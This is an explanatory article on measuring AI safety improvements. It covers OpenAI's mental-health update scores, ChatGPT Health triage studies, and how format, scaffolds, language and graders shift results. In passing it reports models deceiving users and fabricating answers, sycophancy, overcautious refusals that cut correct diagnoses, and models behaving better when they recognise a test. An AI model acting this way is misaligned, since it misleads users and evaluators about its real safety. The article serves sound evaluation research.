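If each of 1,000 prompts has a 20% chance of failing, about 20% of those that fail the first run will fail again when the unchanged model is rerun. If 200 prompts always fail and the other 800 never do, all 200 fail again, and there is no false recovery. In a mixed case, 100 prompts always fail and the other 900 each fail one time in nine. The first run again gives about 200 failures, of which about 111 fail again and 89 pass by chance.

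This is easy to fix. The developer should discard the answers it used to pick the prompts and collect new ones from both the old model and the new one. If the old model then scores 80% and the new one 90%, the improvement is 10 points. A comparison with the old model's original answers, which were all failures, would have suggested 90 points.

Fresh runs don't help when models fail the same prompts every time. Suppose models A and B each consistently fail 200 of 1,000 prompts, but only 40 of those failures overlap. The models are equally good. But on a set made of A's failures, A scores 0% however often the developer runs it, while B fails only the 40 shared prompts and scores 80%. A set made of B's failures would reverse the scores. New versions often have B's advantage because the developer collected the failures when only the old version existed.

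To treat the models equally, the developer can run both on the full pool and keep every prompt that either of them fails. That gives 360 prompts. Each model fails 200 of them, so both score 44%. Taking an equal number of failures from each model would introduce a new error. If A failed 300 prompts and B failed 200 different ones, a set with 100 from each would produce a tie, even though A failed 50% more prompts than B.

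Developers also use past failures as training material, and a model can learn to handle those particular cases without getting better at the general problem. They should therefore hold some cases out, using them neither for training nor for deciding what to change. The reliability of a held-out case depends on its source. OpenAI tested its models against prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. On attacks hidden in simulated email, the score rose from 57.5% for GPT-5.1 Instant to 99.7% for GPT-5.2 Instant. OpenAI warned that the test cases came from the same data as the training material, so they don't show how the model would cope with new attacks. Cases from a different author, or from after the training finished, would be a stronger test.

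Somebody should also read the failures before they go into the set, because some will be grading mistakes. When bad answers are rare, the grader's false alarms can make up much of the set, as they can with a detector's alerts. OpenAI found this kind of mistake when GPT-5.5 scored 86.8% on hateful content, compared with 94.3% for its predecessor. It traced the low score to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow.

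### OpenAI's October 2025 update

On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress, after working with more than 170 mental health experts. It later announced that the update had led to 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its desired behaviour, an estimate for production traffic. OpenAI also published scores on its test sets and results from a clinician review, and these figures were very different.

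The test sets belong to a collection of 13 that OpenAI calls Production Benchmarks. An automated grader marks whether each reply breaks OpenAI's policies. Two of the sets were new: one, labelled mental health, covers conversations with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and the other covers unhealthy emotional reliance on ChatGPT. OpenAI built them around cases its existing models did not yet handle well. On the mental health set, the share of acceptable replies rose from 27.3% for the August version to 92.6% for the October one, so failures fell by 90%. On the emotional reliance set, the share rose from 50.7% to 97.6%, so failures fell by 95%.

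The gains on the two older self-harm sets were smaller. Acceptable replies rose from 87.4% to 93.3% on the set about intent and from 80.5% to 89.0% on the set about instructions, so failures fell by 47% and 44%. OpenAI also reported in its announcement that, on more than 1,000 self-harm and suicide conversations, compliance rose from 77% to 91% and failures fell by 61%.

Here are all the reductions in failures together:

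| Evidence | Compared with | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm and suicide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test sets, automated grader | August version | 90% | 95% | 44%, 47% and 61% |
| OpenAI's estimate for production traffic | August version | 65% | about 80% | 65% |
| Clinicians' ratings of challenging conversations | GPT-4o | 39% | 42% | 52% |

The way OpenAI chose the cases may partly explain the 90% and 95%. OpenAI built all 13 sets around the failures of the models it had at the time. The new sets were not ready when the August version launched, so they were probably built partly around that version's failures. The older sets would have come from the failures of earlier models. If so, the August version had a disadvantage on the new sets that it didn't have on the old ones.

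Lucky recoveries can't explain much of the gain on mental health, because the August version failed most of these conversations repeatedly. OpenAI ran that version on the finished sets, and when it published scores for it again in November, the result was 25.1%, close to the original 27.3%.

There are also good reasons to expect a larger real improvement in the new areas. OpenAI aimed the training at them and used the same written guides to teach the model and to track its performance. The August version also had far more room to improve at 27% than at 87%. The published results can't separate these causes from the choice of cases. To do that, OpenAI could have run both versions on conversations that weren't chosen because either version had failed on them, or added conversations that the October version failed on to the set.

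The nine remaining sets cover topics that the announcement doesn't mention, so they give some idea of how much two versions can differ for other reasons. On these sets, the change ranged from a 12% rise in failures (extremism) to a 58% fall (exploitative sexual content). The falls of 44% and 47% on self-harm are within that range, so they are weak evidence that the work on distress in particular reduced failures.

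For self-harm, the estimated improvement in real traffic (65%) is larger than in any of the tests, so hard cases don't always exaggerate an improvement. OpenAI found the same thing when it measured deception, meaning replies that misrepresent what the model did or how it reasoned. Between GPT-5.1 Thinking and GPT-5.2 Thinking, the deception rate fell by 79% in production traffic (from 7.7% to 1.6%) but by only 54% on adversarial cases (from 11.8% to 5.4%). When testers asked about images they had removed and demanded a strict output format, the newer model made up answers 88.8% of the time, compared with 34.3% for the older one.

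The traffic estimates have weaknesses too. They depend on finding very rare conversations among ordinary ones, and OpenAI didn't publish the starting or final rates. The 65% figure for self-harm also includes the effect of additional safeguards that OpenAI introduced alongside the new model, so it doesn't measure the effect of the model alone.

The clinicians' figures measure a different change from the automated ones. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses and compared the new model with GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default until August. Suppose they objected to 30% of GPT-4o's replies and 18% of the new model's, a fall of 40%. If they would have objected to 24% of the August version's replies, the fall from the October update was only 25%. If they would have objected to 36%, it was 50%. OpenAI did not publish clinicians' ratings of the August version, so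 the clinicians' figures of 39% to 52% can't confirm or refute the automated ones.

The clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of replies, and some of that agreement would happen by chance. Disagreement on this scale can make an improvement look smaller than it is. For example, if 40% of the old model's replies and 10% of the new one's are really undesirable, the true fall is 75%. If each clinician misjudges a random 15% of both the desirable and the undesirable replies, they will object to 43% of the old replies and 22% of the new ones, a fall of 49%. Two such clinicians would agree on about 75% of replies, which is within the range that OpenAI reported.

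All the figures in the table favour the October version, and they come from methods with different flaws, so the improvement was very likely real. Its size is much less certain. OpenAI warned that error rates on its test sets are not representative of average production traffic, so the 7.4% is not an estimate of the chance of a bad reply in an ordinary conversation about mental health.

Outsiders can't settle the matter because they can't inspect the test cases. The software developer Simon Willison complained that OpenAI gave "vanishingly little detail" about what the Production Benchmarks test beyond the category names.

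### What later checks found

When OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, it published new scores for the August and October versions. The large gains on the new sets remained, but one of the self-harm gains disappeared.

| Test set | Fall in failures, as published in October | Fall in failures, as published in November |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 90% | 93% |
| Emotional reliance | 95% | 96% |
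| Self-harm, intent | 47% | 0% |
| Self-harm, instructions | 44% | 60% |

On the intent set, both versions now scored 89.3%. The difference between their October scores may have disappeared by chance. The smallest set that could have produced those scores has 119 prompts, with failures falling from 15 to 8, and a difference of seven prompts could easily disappear on another run. The set may be larger, but OpenAI gave no margins of error. The tests may also have changed, since the August version's score on emotional reliance rose from 50.7% to 68.8%, and OpenAI had said that the new evaluations might evolve.

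Scores for a single model can differ even more between reports. GPT-5.1 Instant scored 65.6% on non-violent illicit behaviour in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) and 90.7% on a category with the same name two months later, in the GPT-5.5 Instant card. OpenAI says values for older models may vary slightly, but 25 points is more than the difference between most models in either table. Readers should therefore compare versions only within one table.

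The later reports also include cases where a new model did worse on a test set but not in live use. On the mental health set, GPT-5.1 Instant failed about twice as often as the October version, 11.7% compared with 5.6%. But in A/B tests, where a company gives different versions to different groups of users, OpenAI saw a slight improvement, with low statistical confidence. OpenAI explained that the test conversations are close to a worst case. They are typically very long, and their earlier turns contain bad replies from past models, so the new model has to break away from a conversation that has already gone wrong. In March 2026, the self-harm failure rate on the standard test set rose from 7.7% for GPT-5.2 Instant to 10.5% for GPT-5.3 Instant, but OpenAI observed no increase in its online tests.

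The hard cases may have revealed a real weakness that the live tests were too small to detect, since bad replies are so rare. If a bad reply occurs once in 10,000 conversations and each group has 20,000 conversations, the old version will produce about two bad replies and a version twice as bad will produce about four. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

Sets of past failures also become less useful once models pass nearly all the cases. By December 2025, GPT-5.2 Instant scored 99.5% on the mental health set that the August version had mostly failed. OpenAI then added conversations with simulated users, partly because scores on earlier tests had reached their ceiling, and GPT-5.2 Instant scored 100% on the mental health part of those. A developer can add new failures to a set, but these will come from its current model, so the next version will start with the same advantage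 that the October version probably had.

OpenAI has since improved how it reports differences. For GPT-5.5 Instant, it marked the statistically significant ones using an exact McNemar test. The test ignores prompts where two versions do equally well and compares the number that only the old version fails with the number that only the new one fails. If the new version fails 12 prompts that the old one passed, and passes 4 that the old one failed, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The model's small drop on the standard self-harm set, from 88.4% to 87.8%, was not significant by this test.

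Evidence from outside OpenAI is thinner. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* used its 14 conversations to compare GPT-4o with an intermediate model and with GPT-5-mini, the smallest model of the GPT-5 generation. For recognizing crises, GPT-4o scored 8.41 out of ten and GPT-5-mini scored 9.20. In the conversation with the 17-year-old, GPT-4o's average fell to 3.6 in the second and third turns, while GPT-5-mini's never went below 7.8. These differences are in the same direction as the clinicians' ratings.

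However, the safety of the models' advice declined from 9.70 to 9.28. The drop was sharpest in a conversation about panic attacks, where GPT-4o scored 9.68 and GPT-5-mini 7.64. A test set built from missed crises would not have been designed to catch this, because the newer model's fault was giving advice that, under the grading criteria, only professionals should give. The study is small and did not test the August or October version of ChatGPT's default model, so it is not direct evidence about the October update. One of the two researchers founded the company that supplied the automated grader, and they had not yet compared the grader's scores with those of human clinicians.

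OpenAI returned to the subject in May 2026 with *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*. The company had trained ChatGPT to connect warning signs that appear gradually, and had added short notes that carry those signs from one conversation to the next. In tests designed to imitate high-risk situations, safe responses within one long conversation improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Across separate conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant's safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

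OpenAI gave no starting rates, but a score can't exceed 100%, so one that improved by 50% must have started at two thirds or below. ChatGPT was therefore failing at least a third of these suicide and self-harm cases before the update, or at least half if OpenAI meant percentage points. Without the starting rates, we also can't rank the improvements. A rise from 40% to 60% is a 50% improvement and removes a third of the failures, while a rise from 80% to 93% is only a 16% improvement but removes nearly two thirds of them.

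OpenAI also checked ordinary chats, where users showed no meaningful preference between responses with and without the notes. That is reassuring about everyday quality, but it is a weak test for false alarms because few ordinary chats look like a crisis. A harder test would use harmless conversations that resemble dangerous ones, such as a nurse asking which doses of a painkiller are toxic or a novelist working on a scene about a suicide. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release in September 2026, gives safer answers to challenging requests from real use and from human attackers, while refusing fewer harmless requests.

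## Making the test resemble real use

After choosing the test conversations, the developer of the crisis referral has to decide how to present them to the model. Testers often send a single tidy message in English directly to the model and ask for an answer that is easy to score. A real user may write in another language, leave out important details and continue the conversation for an hour, in an app that remembers earlier chats and has its own safeguards.

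Testers simplify because a comparison is fairest when both versions face identical conditions. A simplified test can give the wrong failure rate and still show which version is safer, if the simplification affects both versions equally. In several recent tests, however, the same simplification had very different effects on different models.

### The ChatGPT Health dispute

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which answers health questions inside ChatGPT, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, began testing its advice on how urgently people should seek care, which doctors call triage. Their paper, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), used 30 medical scenarios, each written twice, with and without findings such as lab results. Three physicians decided what the patient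 in each case should do: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency room now. For half of the 60 cases, they accepted either of two neighbouring levels of urgency.

The researchers ran each case in 16 versions, which gave 960 answers. They varied the patient's race and gender, whether the message included a remark that might sway the answer (such as someone playing down the symptoms), and whether the patient faced an obstacle such as having no insurance. Every message also contained exam-style instructions. ChatGPT Health had to use only the information in the message, explain itself in at most 150 words, choose exactly one of the four levels and state its confidence. It had to choose even if it would normally have asked a question.

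ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 52% of clear emergencies. It also sent many people to a doctor unnecessarily, giving the right advice in only 35% of cases where staying at home was safe.

The 52% figure is 33 misses in 64 answers, all about two conditions. ChatGPT Health underrated the urgency of an asthma attack in 28 of 32 answers, and of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in 5 of 32. When the researchers later added stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta, it got all 128 answers right, which brings the overall miss rate down to 33 of 192, or 17%. Neither percentage measures how often ChatGPT Health misses an emergency in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the mix of emergencies. In 12 other scenarios, including appendicitis and a blood clot in the leg, the physicians accepted either the emergency room or a visit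 within 48 hours, so advice to wait a day could not count as a miss.

One reviewer raised the problem of the two conditions in the study's published peer reviews. The reviewer also objected that 960 answers are not 960 separate tests if the variations hardly change the result. Rewording 50 conversations twenty times each has the same weakness.

The researchers also checked whether ChatGPT Health displayed its crisis alert, which directs users to the 988 line. The alert appeared 41 times in 224 conversations about suicidal thoughts. It appeared in 17% of conversations where the person had identified a method, 24% where the person had active thoughts but no method, and 6% where the thoughts were passive. The lowest-risk group had the lowest alert rate, so these figures don't support the statement by Nadkarni, the senior author, in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical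 Triage* (2026) that the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk".

Two of the seven scenarios produced 39 of the 41 alerts, so any ranking by risk depends mostly on which risk group those two are placed in. In one of them, a person who had identified a method got the alert in all 16 conversations without lab results and in none of the 16 with them. In the other, about a patient whose antidepressants had failed, the alert appeared in all 16 conversations with lab results and in 7 of the 16 without. The study's table counts this patient's thoughts as active, although the scenario's title calls them passive. Moving the scenario to the passive group would raise that group's rate to 39% and produce the inversion. It is therefore safer to call the alerts inconsistent than inverted. The inconsistency is still concerning, because in two of the three scenarios where the person had identified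 a method, the alert appeared in none of the 64 conversations.

OpenAI told Pulse Today, a news site for doctors, that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. A reviewer had made a similar objection before publication and suggested letting the model answer freely. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that requiring a single-letter answer makes the results reproducible and leaves less room for interpretation. They had not tried any other wording, and they accepted that a forced choice might suppress the hedged advice the model would otherwise give. But they argued that their error rates were probably a lower bound, because real users would describe their symptoms less clearly than the researchers had.

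### Answer format and wording

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) in Sydney tested how much the exam format mattered. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* at first seemed to support OpenAI. The original version, from March 2026, covered five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 17 new scenarios. The models chose the right urgency 63.6% of the time under exam-style instructions and 70.1% of the time when the message read like one from a patient and they could answer freely.

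The difference was much larger on one asthma case, which the researchers ran 25 times in each format. When the models had to choose a letter, GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models recommended emergency care in 0% to 24% of runs, but in free text they recommended it every time. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats. A buyer comparing Gemini with Claude on that case would have seen a large safety gap only in the multiple-choice format.

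Fraile Navarro and colleagues report a possible explanation from related work on small, freely available models. Internal signals associated with medicine were active in both formats while the models read the case, but inactive when they picked a letter. Choosing a letter may therefore be a somewhat different task from giving advice.

But the March test was a weak replication. The scenarios were new, and the patient with ketoacidosis was much sicker than the one in the original study. The natural messages also differed from the exam in several ways at once. When the researchers reused the original prompts for two cases, removing the constraints did not help consistently. On the asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care under the full exam instructions but something less urgent in all four attempts without them.

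They then ran a closer replication on the original 60 cases, using six models. They had a language model rewrite each case as a patient might put it, without adding or removing facts. They replaced eight rewrites that a physician found had changed the content or the urgency. This let them vary the wording and the answer format separately.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Right urgency |
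|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with all the exam instructions | 81.8% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% |
| Patient's | One letter | 84.4% |
| Patient's | Free text | 78.7% |

This time free text did slightly worse. The models did best when they read a patient's message and chose a lettered answer, a combination few real users would ask for.

On the four emergency cases from the original study, free text looked far worse. The models underrated 17% of emergencies under the exam instructions, 21% when they answered a patient's message with a letter, and 50% when they answered it in free text. But every free-text answer counted as a miss advised the patient to get care the same day. The scale has no level between "within 24–48 hours" and "now", so the automated graders put same-day advice in the lower category. Whether that is a miss depends on the patient. Someone with worsening asthma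 who reads "today" at nine in the evening may well wait until morning. A developer should decide how to grade "today" before running the test, or add a level for it.

The format can greatly change a triage score, but this doesn't show that ChatGPT Health triages well. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test it, because OpenAI doesn't offer it in Australia, and they relied on two automated graders that disagreed on 11.5% of the free-text answers to patients' messages. They also note that on the plain versions of the four emergency cases, with no swaying remark and no obstacle to care, ChatGPT Health made only one mistake, an error rate of 25% rather than 52%. That comparison is too generous, because ChatGPT Health underrated the asthma case without measurements in 15 of its 16 versions, and the plain version happened to be the exception.

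Other results in the same paper suggest that the exam format was not the whole problem. On the original asthma and ketoacidosis prompts without measurements, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care all 32 times, while ChatGPT Health missed 15 of the same 32 and Claude Opus 4.6 missed 16. The format may still have lowered ChatGPT Health's accuracy more than GPT-5.2's, since models differ so much in how they respond to it. Testing this would require running the original cases on ChatGPT Health in both formats.

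The wording of a message can matter as much as its format. In the ketoacidosis case, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care in all eight versions of the message, but in only one of the eight when the user added that a relative thought they were fine. Ramaswamy and colleagues found a smaller effect in ChatGPT Health, which changed its recommendation in 13% of borderline answers with such a remark and 3% without. Real people often make these remarks, so a test set without them may make a model look safer than it is.

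Neither group tested the claim that vaguer messages would produce more missed emergencies. The rewritten cases kept every fact, but a real patient might leave some out. The original study provides some indirect evidence, because half of its cases left out the measurements. Without them, accuracy on the clear cases fell from 78% to 55%, mostly because of false alarms. When people could safely stay at home, ChatGPT Health gave the right advice 66% of the time with measurements and 5% without. But it missed slightly fewer emergencies without measurements (47%, compared with 56%). Missing information can therefore make a model more cautious, so the 52% rate of missed emergencies is not necessarily a lower bound for real use.

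### Length of conversation

All of these triage tests stopped after one reply, but a doctor would normally ask questions before deciding. In the closer replication, 60% of the free-text answers asked the patient to check or report something and made more urgent care depend on the result. A one-message test can't measure what happens after that.

Suppose 100 people with emergencies write to a chatbot. It sends 50 straight to hospital and asks the other 50 whether they can finish a sentence without stopping for breath. Of those 50, 40 reply, and the chatbot sends 36 of them to hospital. It has given the right advice to 86 people, but a test that scored only its first message would give a result of 50%. A longer test could overstate how many people get the right advice. If the person in the test always answers the question, as a simulated user probably would, the result won't account for the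 ten people who closed the app.

Long conversations also give a model more opportunities to fail. If each reply independently has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply in a conversation with 40 replies is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. But real replies are not independent. A model that has already gone along with a delusion may be more likely to do so again, which would concentrate the harmful replies in fewer conversations and make those conversations worse. The developer therefore can't work out the rate for long conversations from a test of short ones. It could place the same disclosure of suicidal thoughts in the first message, the twentieth and the sixtieth, and compare how often the referral appears.

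A developer should also say whether a failure rate is per reply or per conversation. In the example above, halving the rate of harmful replies from 1% to 0.5% would cut the share of 40-reply conversations with at least one harmful reply from 33% to 18%, a reduction of about 45%.

### What the system knows about the user

The same answer can be safe for one person and dangerous for another. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot asked how to get in shape for a big event. It suggests a moderate calorie deficit and regular exercise. That advice is fine for a healthy 27-year-old runner but could harm a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

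To measure this difference, the researchers collected questions about health and money that anyone might ask, and had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answer them. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice invented users with low, medium and high vulnerability. An automated grader then rated every answer for safety from 1 to 7, once without the user's profile and once with it.

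Without the profile, the average rating was about 5, which the scale defines as safe. With it, the same answers scored about 3, or somewhat unsafe, for highly vulnerable users, and slightly higher than without it for low-vulnerability users.

An overall average can hide the problem. Gemini's health answers scored 5.1 without a profile, 5.3 for users with low vulnerability and 2.9 for users with high vulnerability. If nine in ten users had low vulnerability and one in ten had high, the average with profiles would also be 5.1. Testing without profiles would then give the correct average but wouldn't show that one user in ten was getting unsafe advice.

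Real users might mention the facts that matter, so in a second experiment Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five personal details to each question and collected new answers. To choose the details, they asked professionals which were most relevant to safety and asked regular chatbot users which they would be most likely to mention. The two lists were nearly the same. With the details included, ratings for highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to almost 4, but remained about a point below the ratings without a profile.

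The sizes of these gaps are uncertain. The researchers did not check the grader against human experts, and a grader that has just read about someone's debts and illness might give any advice a lower rating. People may also disclose less in practice than they say they would in a survey. A low rating doesn't always mean the model made a mistake, since the user may not have mentioned an eating disorder. The model could still begin with a question, or add a caution for people with a history of eating problems.

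Products now often use information from earlier conversations. ChatGPT has a memory feature, and OpenAI's safety notes carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. Testers who open a new account for every conversation exclude this information, so they may underestimate how well the product protects regular users. They could also miss new failures, such as a note about a crisis last year that triggers referrals whenever the user mentions feeling tired. Kempermann and colleagues did not test memory, which requires building up a history in each account first.

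### Language

The developer's claim about its crisis referral covers only people who write in English. To extend the claim to other languages, the developer would need to test both the model and any filter that checks the model's answers, because the filter may also be a language model that works better in some languages than in others.

Pakzad and Nissani, in *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, tested three such filters for Mozilla.ai. They wrote 30 questions that asylum seekers or the officials handling their cases might ask, made matching Farsi versions, and collected answers from three chatbots. Each filter then checked the answers against written rules, once with the rules in English and once in Farsi. Only the language of the rules changed between the two checks, so the verdicts should have been the same.

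The results varied widely between filters. Glider, which scores answers from 0 to 4, changed its score by at least two points for 22 to 32 of each chatbot's 60 answers. A filter that used OpenAI's small model GPT-5-nano to pass or fail each answer reversed its verdict on 6 to 13 of the 60. FlowJudge, which scores from 1 to 5, changed its score by two points for no more than two of the 60.

FlowJudge looks the most reliable, but its scores may have been stable because it rated nearly everything highly. Its averages ranged from 4.2 to 5.0. It gave Mistral Small's Farsi answers 4.7 or 4.8, while the human rater gave them 3.6. A consistency test therefore has to include answers that the filter should reject.

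GPT-5-nano had the opposite problem with Mistral Small's English answers. It failed 11 of 30 under the English rules and 3 under the Farsi rules, while the human rater failed none. If the rater was right, translating the rules into Farsi removed most of the false alarms. But GPT-5-nano failed more of the other two chatbots' Farsi answers under the Farsi rules than under the English ones, so this result doesn't show that Farsi rules are better in general.

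Some of these changes may have nothing to do with language. The researchers ran Glider and FlowJudge only once, so they could not tell how much the scores would vary if they ran the same filter with the same rules again. One researcher, a Farsi speaker with experience of refugee issues, supplied all the human ratings. A larger study would need repeated runs and more raters.

Translation also misses some of what changes with the user's circumstances. Pakzad and Nissani note that telling someone to contact their country's embassy is ordinary advice for a traveller, but could expose a political asylum seeker to persecution. A filter that processes Farsi without errors could still approve that advice if its rules didn't mention the danger.

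### The product's settings and added software

Companies add standing instructions, web search, filters and other features to a model before people use it. ChatGPT Health's crisis alert is one of these additions, so a tester who sends messages straight to the underlying model would probably never see it. Ramaswamy and colleagues avoided this problem by using the public website with its default settings. But they ran their main test between 9 and 11 January and the textbook emergencies on 27 January. OpenAI may have updated the model in between, which could explain some of the difference between the two sets of results.

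Developers also put models inside scaffolds, which are software that lets a model use tools, check its own work or divide up a task. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models directly and in three kinds of scaffold. One scaffold let the model use simple tools, one had a second copy of the model criticise the answer, and one split the question into parts and combined the results. The tests covered social bias, common misconceptions, refusing the right requests, and sycophancy (agreeing with people to please them).

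Across 60,112 scored answers, the models gave a safe or correct answer 75.9% of the time when tested directly, 75.1% with tools and 75.0% with the critic. Both drops were within the two-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as too small to matter. The rate fell to 68.6% with the scaffold that split up questions.

The test's format may have caused much of that fall. Most of the questions were multiple-choice, and when the scaffold split them up, it usually left out the answer options. The model then answered the parts as open questions, and a final step turned the results back into one of the options. On the misconceptions test, the score fell from 83.5% to 64.2%. Real users rarely give a chatbot a list of options, so they might never encounter this failure. But a product could lose a warning sign in the same way if the step that looks up a medicine's dose never receives the sentence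 in which the user says they want to die.

Gringras then compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of 220 questions, using five of the models. These are some of the results:

| Test | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (share not sycophantic) | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| Social bias (share unbiased) | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| Common misconceptions (share correct) | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| General knowledge (share correct) | 85.4% | 76.2% |

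The models looked safer when they answered in their own words than in multiple choice, but they did worse on general knowledge. An automated grader marked the open answers, while a program matched the multiple-choice ones, so the difference in marking may explain part of each gap. The format also affected the ranking. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 came first in multiple choice and Claude Opus 4.6 came first in open-ended answers.

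Averages across models can hide large effects. The scaffold that split up questions barely changed the average sycophancy score, but Claude Opus 4.6 did 16.8 points worse with it and Llama 4 did 18.8 points better. A developer who saw only the average might conclude that the scaffold was harmless and use it with Claude. Gringras recommends testing each configuration separately. The study's scaffolds were basic and lacked the search tools and custom instructions of a commercial product, so the exact figures may not carry over. Gringras also used Claude Opus 4.6 to help build the test, but the overall fall was still 5.6 points without that model in the analysis.

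### When a model recognises a test

A model may detect that it is being tested from exam instructions, invented patients or unusually tidy messages. If its training rewarded it for doing well on similar prompts, it may be more careful in the test than with a real user. Fraile Navarro and colleagues cite papers from 2024 and 2025 as evidence that models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. Their own experiments can't show whether this happened with the triage questions, because the exam format could change an answer for other reasons.

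A model can also appear to become safer because it has become better at recognising tests. Suppose a model gives a bad reply in 10% of risky conversations, but always behaves well when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of the test conversations, it will fail 5% of them. If the next version is no safer but recognises 90%, it will fail only 1%. The developer could then report 80% fewer failures even though users are no better protected.

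A tester can look for signs that a model recognizes tests by removing the obvious clues and checking whether the failure rate rises, or by replaying real conversations, as OpenAI did before it released GPT-5.5. If the model behaves worse on the realistic versions, recognition is one possible cause. To narrow down the cause, the tester would have to keep the facts, length and language the same and change only the clues.

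## Scoring the answers

The developer of the crisis referral has run its conversations with the referral turned off and on, and someone has to decide which replies were bad. Clinicians can read a few dozen replies, but for thousands, developers usually use an automated grader. Changing the grader's instructions can affect the result as much as changing the product.

### Defining a bad answer

Under the developer's claim, a reply is already bad if it offers no way to reach local help. That doesn't settle some cases, such as "please talk to someone you trust", or an American phone number for a user who has mentioned living in Leeds. Clinicians should decide how to score these cases before anyone sees the results, because afterwards they may know which version a decision favours.

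Many safety tests count a refusal as a good answer. That works for requests for bomb-making instructions, but "I'm sorry, I can't discuss that" is a terrible reply to someone who is suicidal. Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, points out that scoring answers only as "refused" or "answered" can't show whether a model was safe, too cautious, incapable or confused about the instruction. He recommends separate labels for whether the answer did the task, whether it followed the policy, whether it posed a visible risk and whether it was a refusal.

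Giving models credit for refusing can also hide a loss of usefulness. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, Afrasyab (2026) gave four models medical questions, many of which lacked important facts. The models answered once with an ordinary prompt and once with a cautious one, which told them to list the missing evidence and avoid a definite diagnosis when there wasn't enough. According to an automated grader, the share of overconfident answers fell from 49.3% with the ordinary prompt to 24.7% with the cautious one.

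The grader counted any answer that declined to diagnose as safe, even when the case contained everything a doctor would need. Afrasyab therefore looked separately at 330 pairs of answers to complete cases with a known diagnosis. Correct diagnoses fell from 80.3% to 50.3% under the cautious prompt. (Another automated grader marked these answers, and no clinician had checked its marks.)

### Writing the criteria

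*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 12 versions of the instructions for one grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which marked six models' answers to the 400 HarmBench requests. All 12 defined harm as specific, usable information that would help someone do what the request described. Some told the grader to check each claim separately, and others told it to judge the answer as a whole. Some gave it an expert persona. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers marked harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the instructions.

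Ordinary phrasing caused much of this swing. Three versions asked for the same claim-by-claim check and gave the grader an expert persona, yet the share of DeepSeek V3's answers graded harmful was 13.3% with the first, 15.3% with the second and 33.3% with the third. The third called the grader a "seasoned content safety specialist", while one of the others called it a "senior AI safety evaluator". The job title can't be the whole explanation, because the third version was also the strictest on DeepSeek V3 without a persona.

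The wording mattered mainly for copyright requests. Their harm rates changed by 39.6 points, while no other category's changed by more than 5.4. Copyright requests make up a quarter of HarmBench, so they alone could shift an overall score by about 10 points. Graders probably disagree about them because it is unclear whether a close paraphrase of a song counts as harm.

DeepSeek V3 scored least safe under all 12 wordings, but models with similar scores changed rank. Claude Sonnet had a lower rate of harmful answers than GLM-5 under one wording (5.8% compared with 7.9%) and a higher rate under another (16.8% compared with 15.0%). Zhang had no human labels, so the study can't show which wording was right. A developer can still guard against this by choosing several wordings in advance and publishing the result under each. If the new version scores better than the old one under all of them, the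 choice among those wordings can't explain the improvement.

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, found a similar weakness in graders that assess AI agents. Rewording the criteria without changing their meaning flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond the normal variation between runs. Between 18% and 43% of all flips were on unambiguous cases.

Graders can also respond too little to changes in meaning. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, 2026) gave 13 graders altered definitions of safety, such as one under which sexual content was acceptable. As Reynolds summarises the results, the graders changed 5% of their verdicts on average, when the new definitions required changes to more than 15%. The graders followed the same rules more than twice as well when the researchers presented the work as a neutral sorting task.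 Alloula and colleagues conclude that graders mostly apply the idea of safety they learned in training. A developer whose criteria fail a polite refusal that doesn't include a helpline should therefore first test the grader on a few such refusals.

### When the same criteria train the model

OpenAI uses the same written guides to train ChatGPT and to track its progress. This is reasonable, since a model that follows a good guide should give good answers. But the score then measures how well the model follows the guide, so it can't reveal a problem that the guide leaves out.

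Suppose the criteria for a crisis reply give points for expressing concern, naming a helpline and withholding methods, but not for asking whether the person is in immediate danger. Training on these criteria could raise the score from 60% to 95% while the model asks that question less often. The developer could have other clinicians write a second set of criteria without seeing the first. If the score on the second set rises only from 60% to 70%, that smaller rise is better evidence of how much the replies improved. An automated grader from the same company as the model may not help, because the grader and the model may have learned the same idea of a safe answer.

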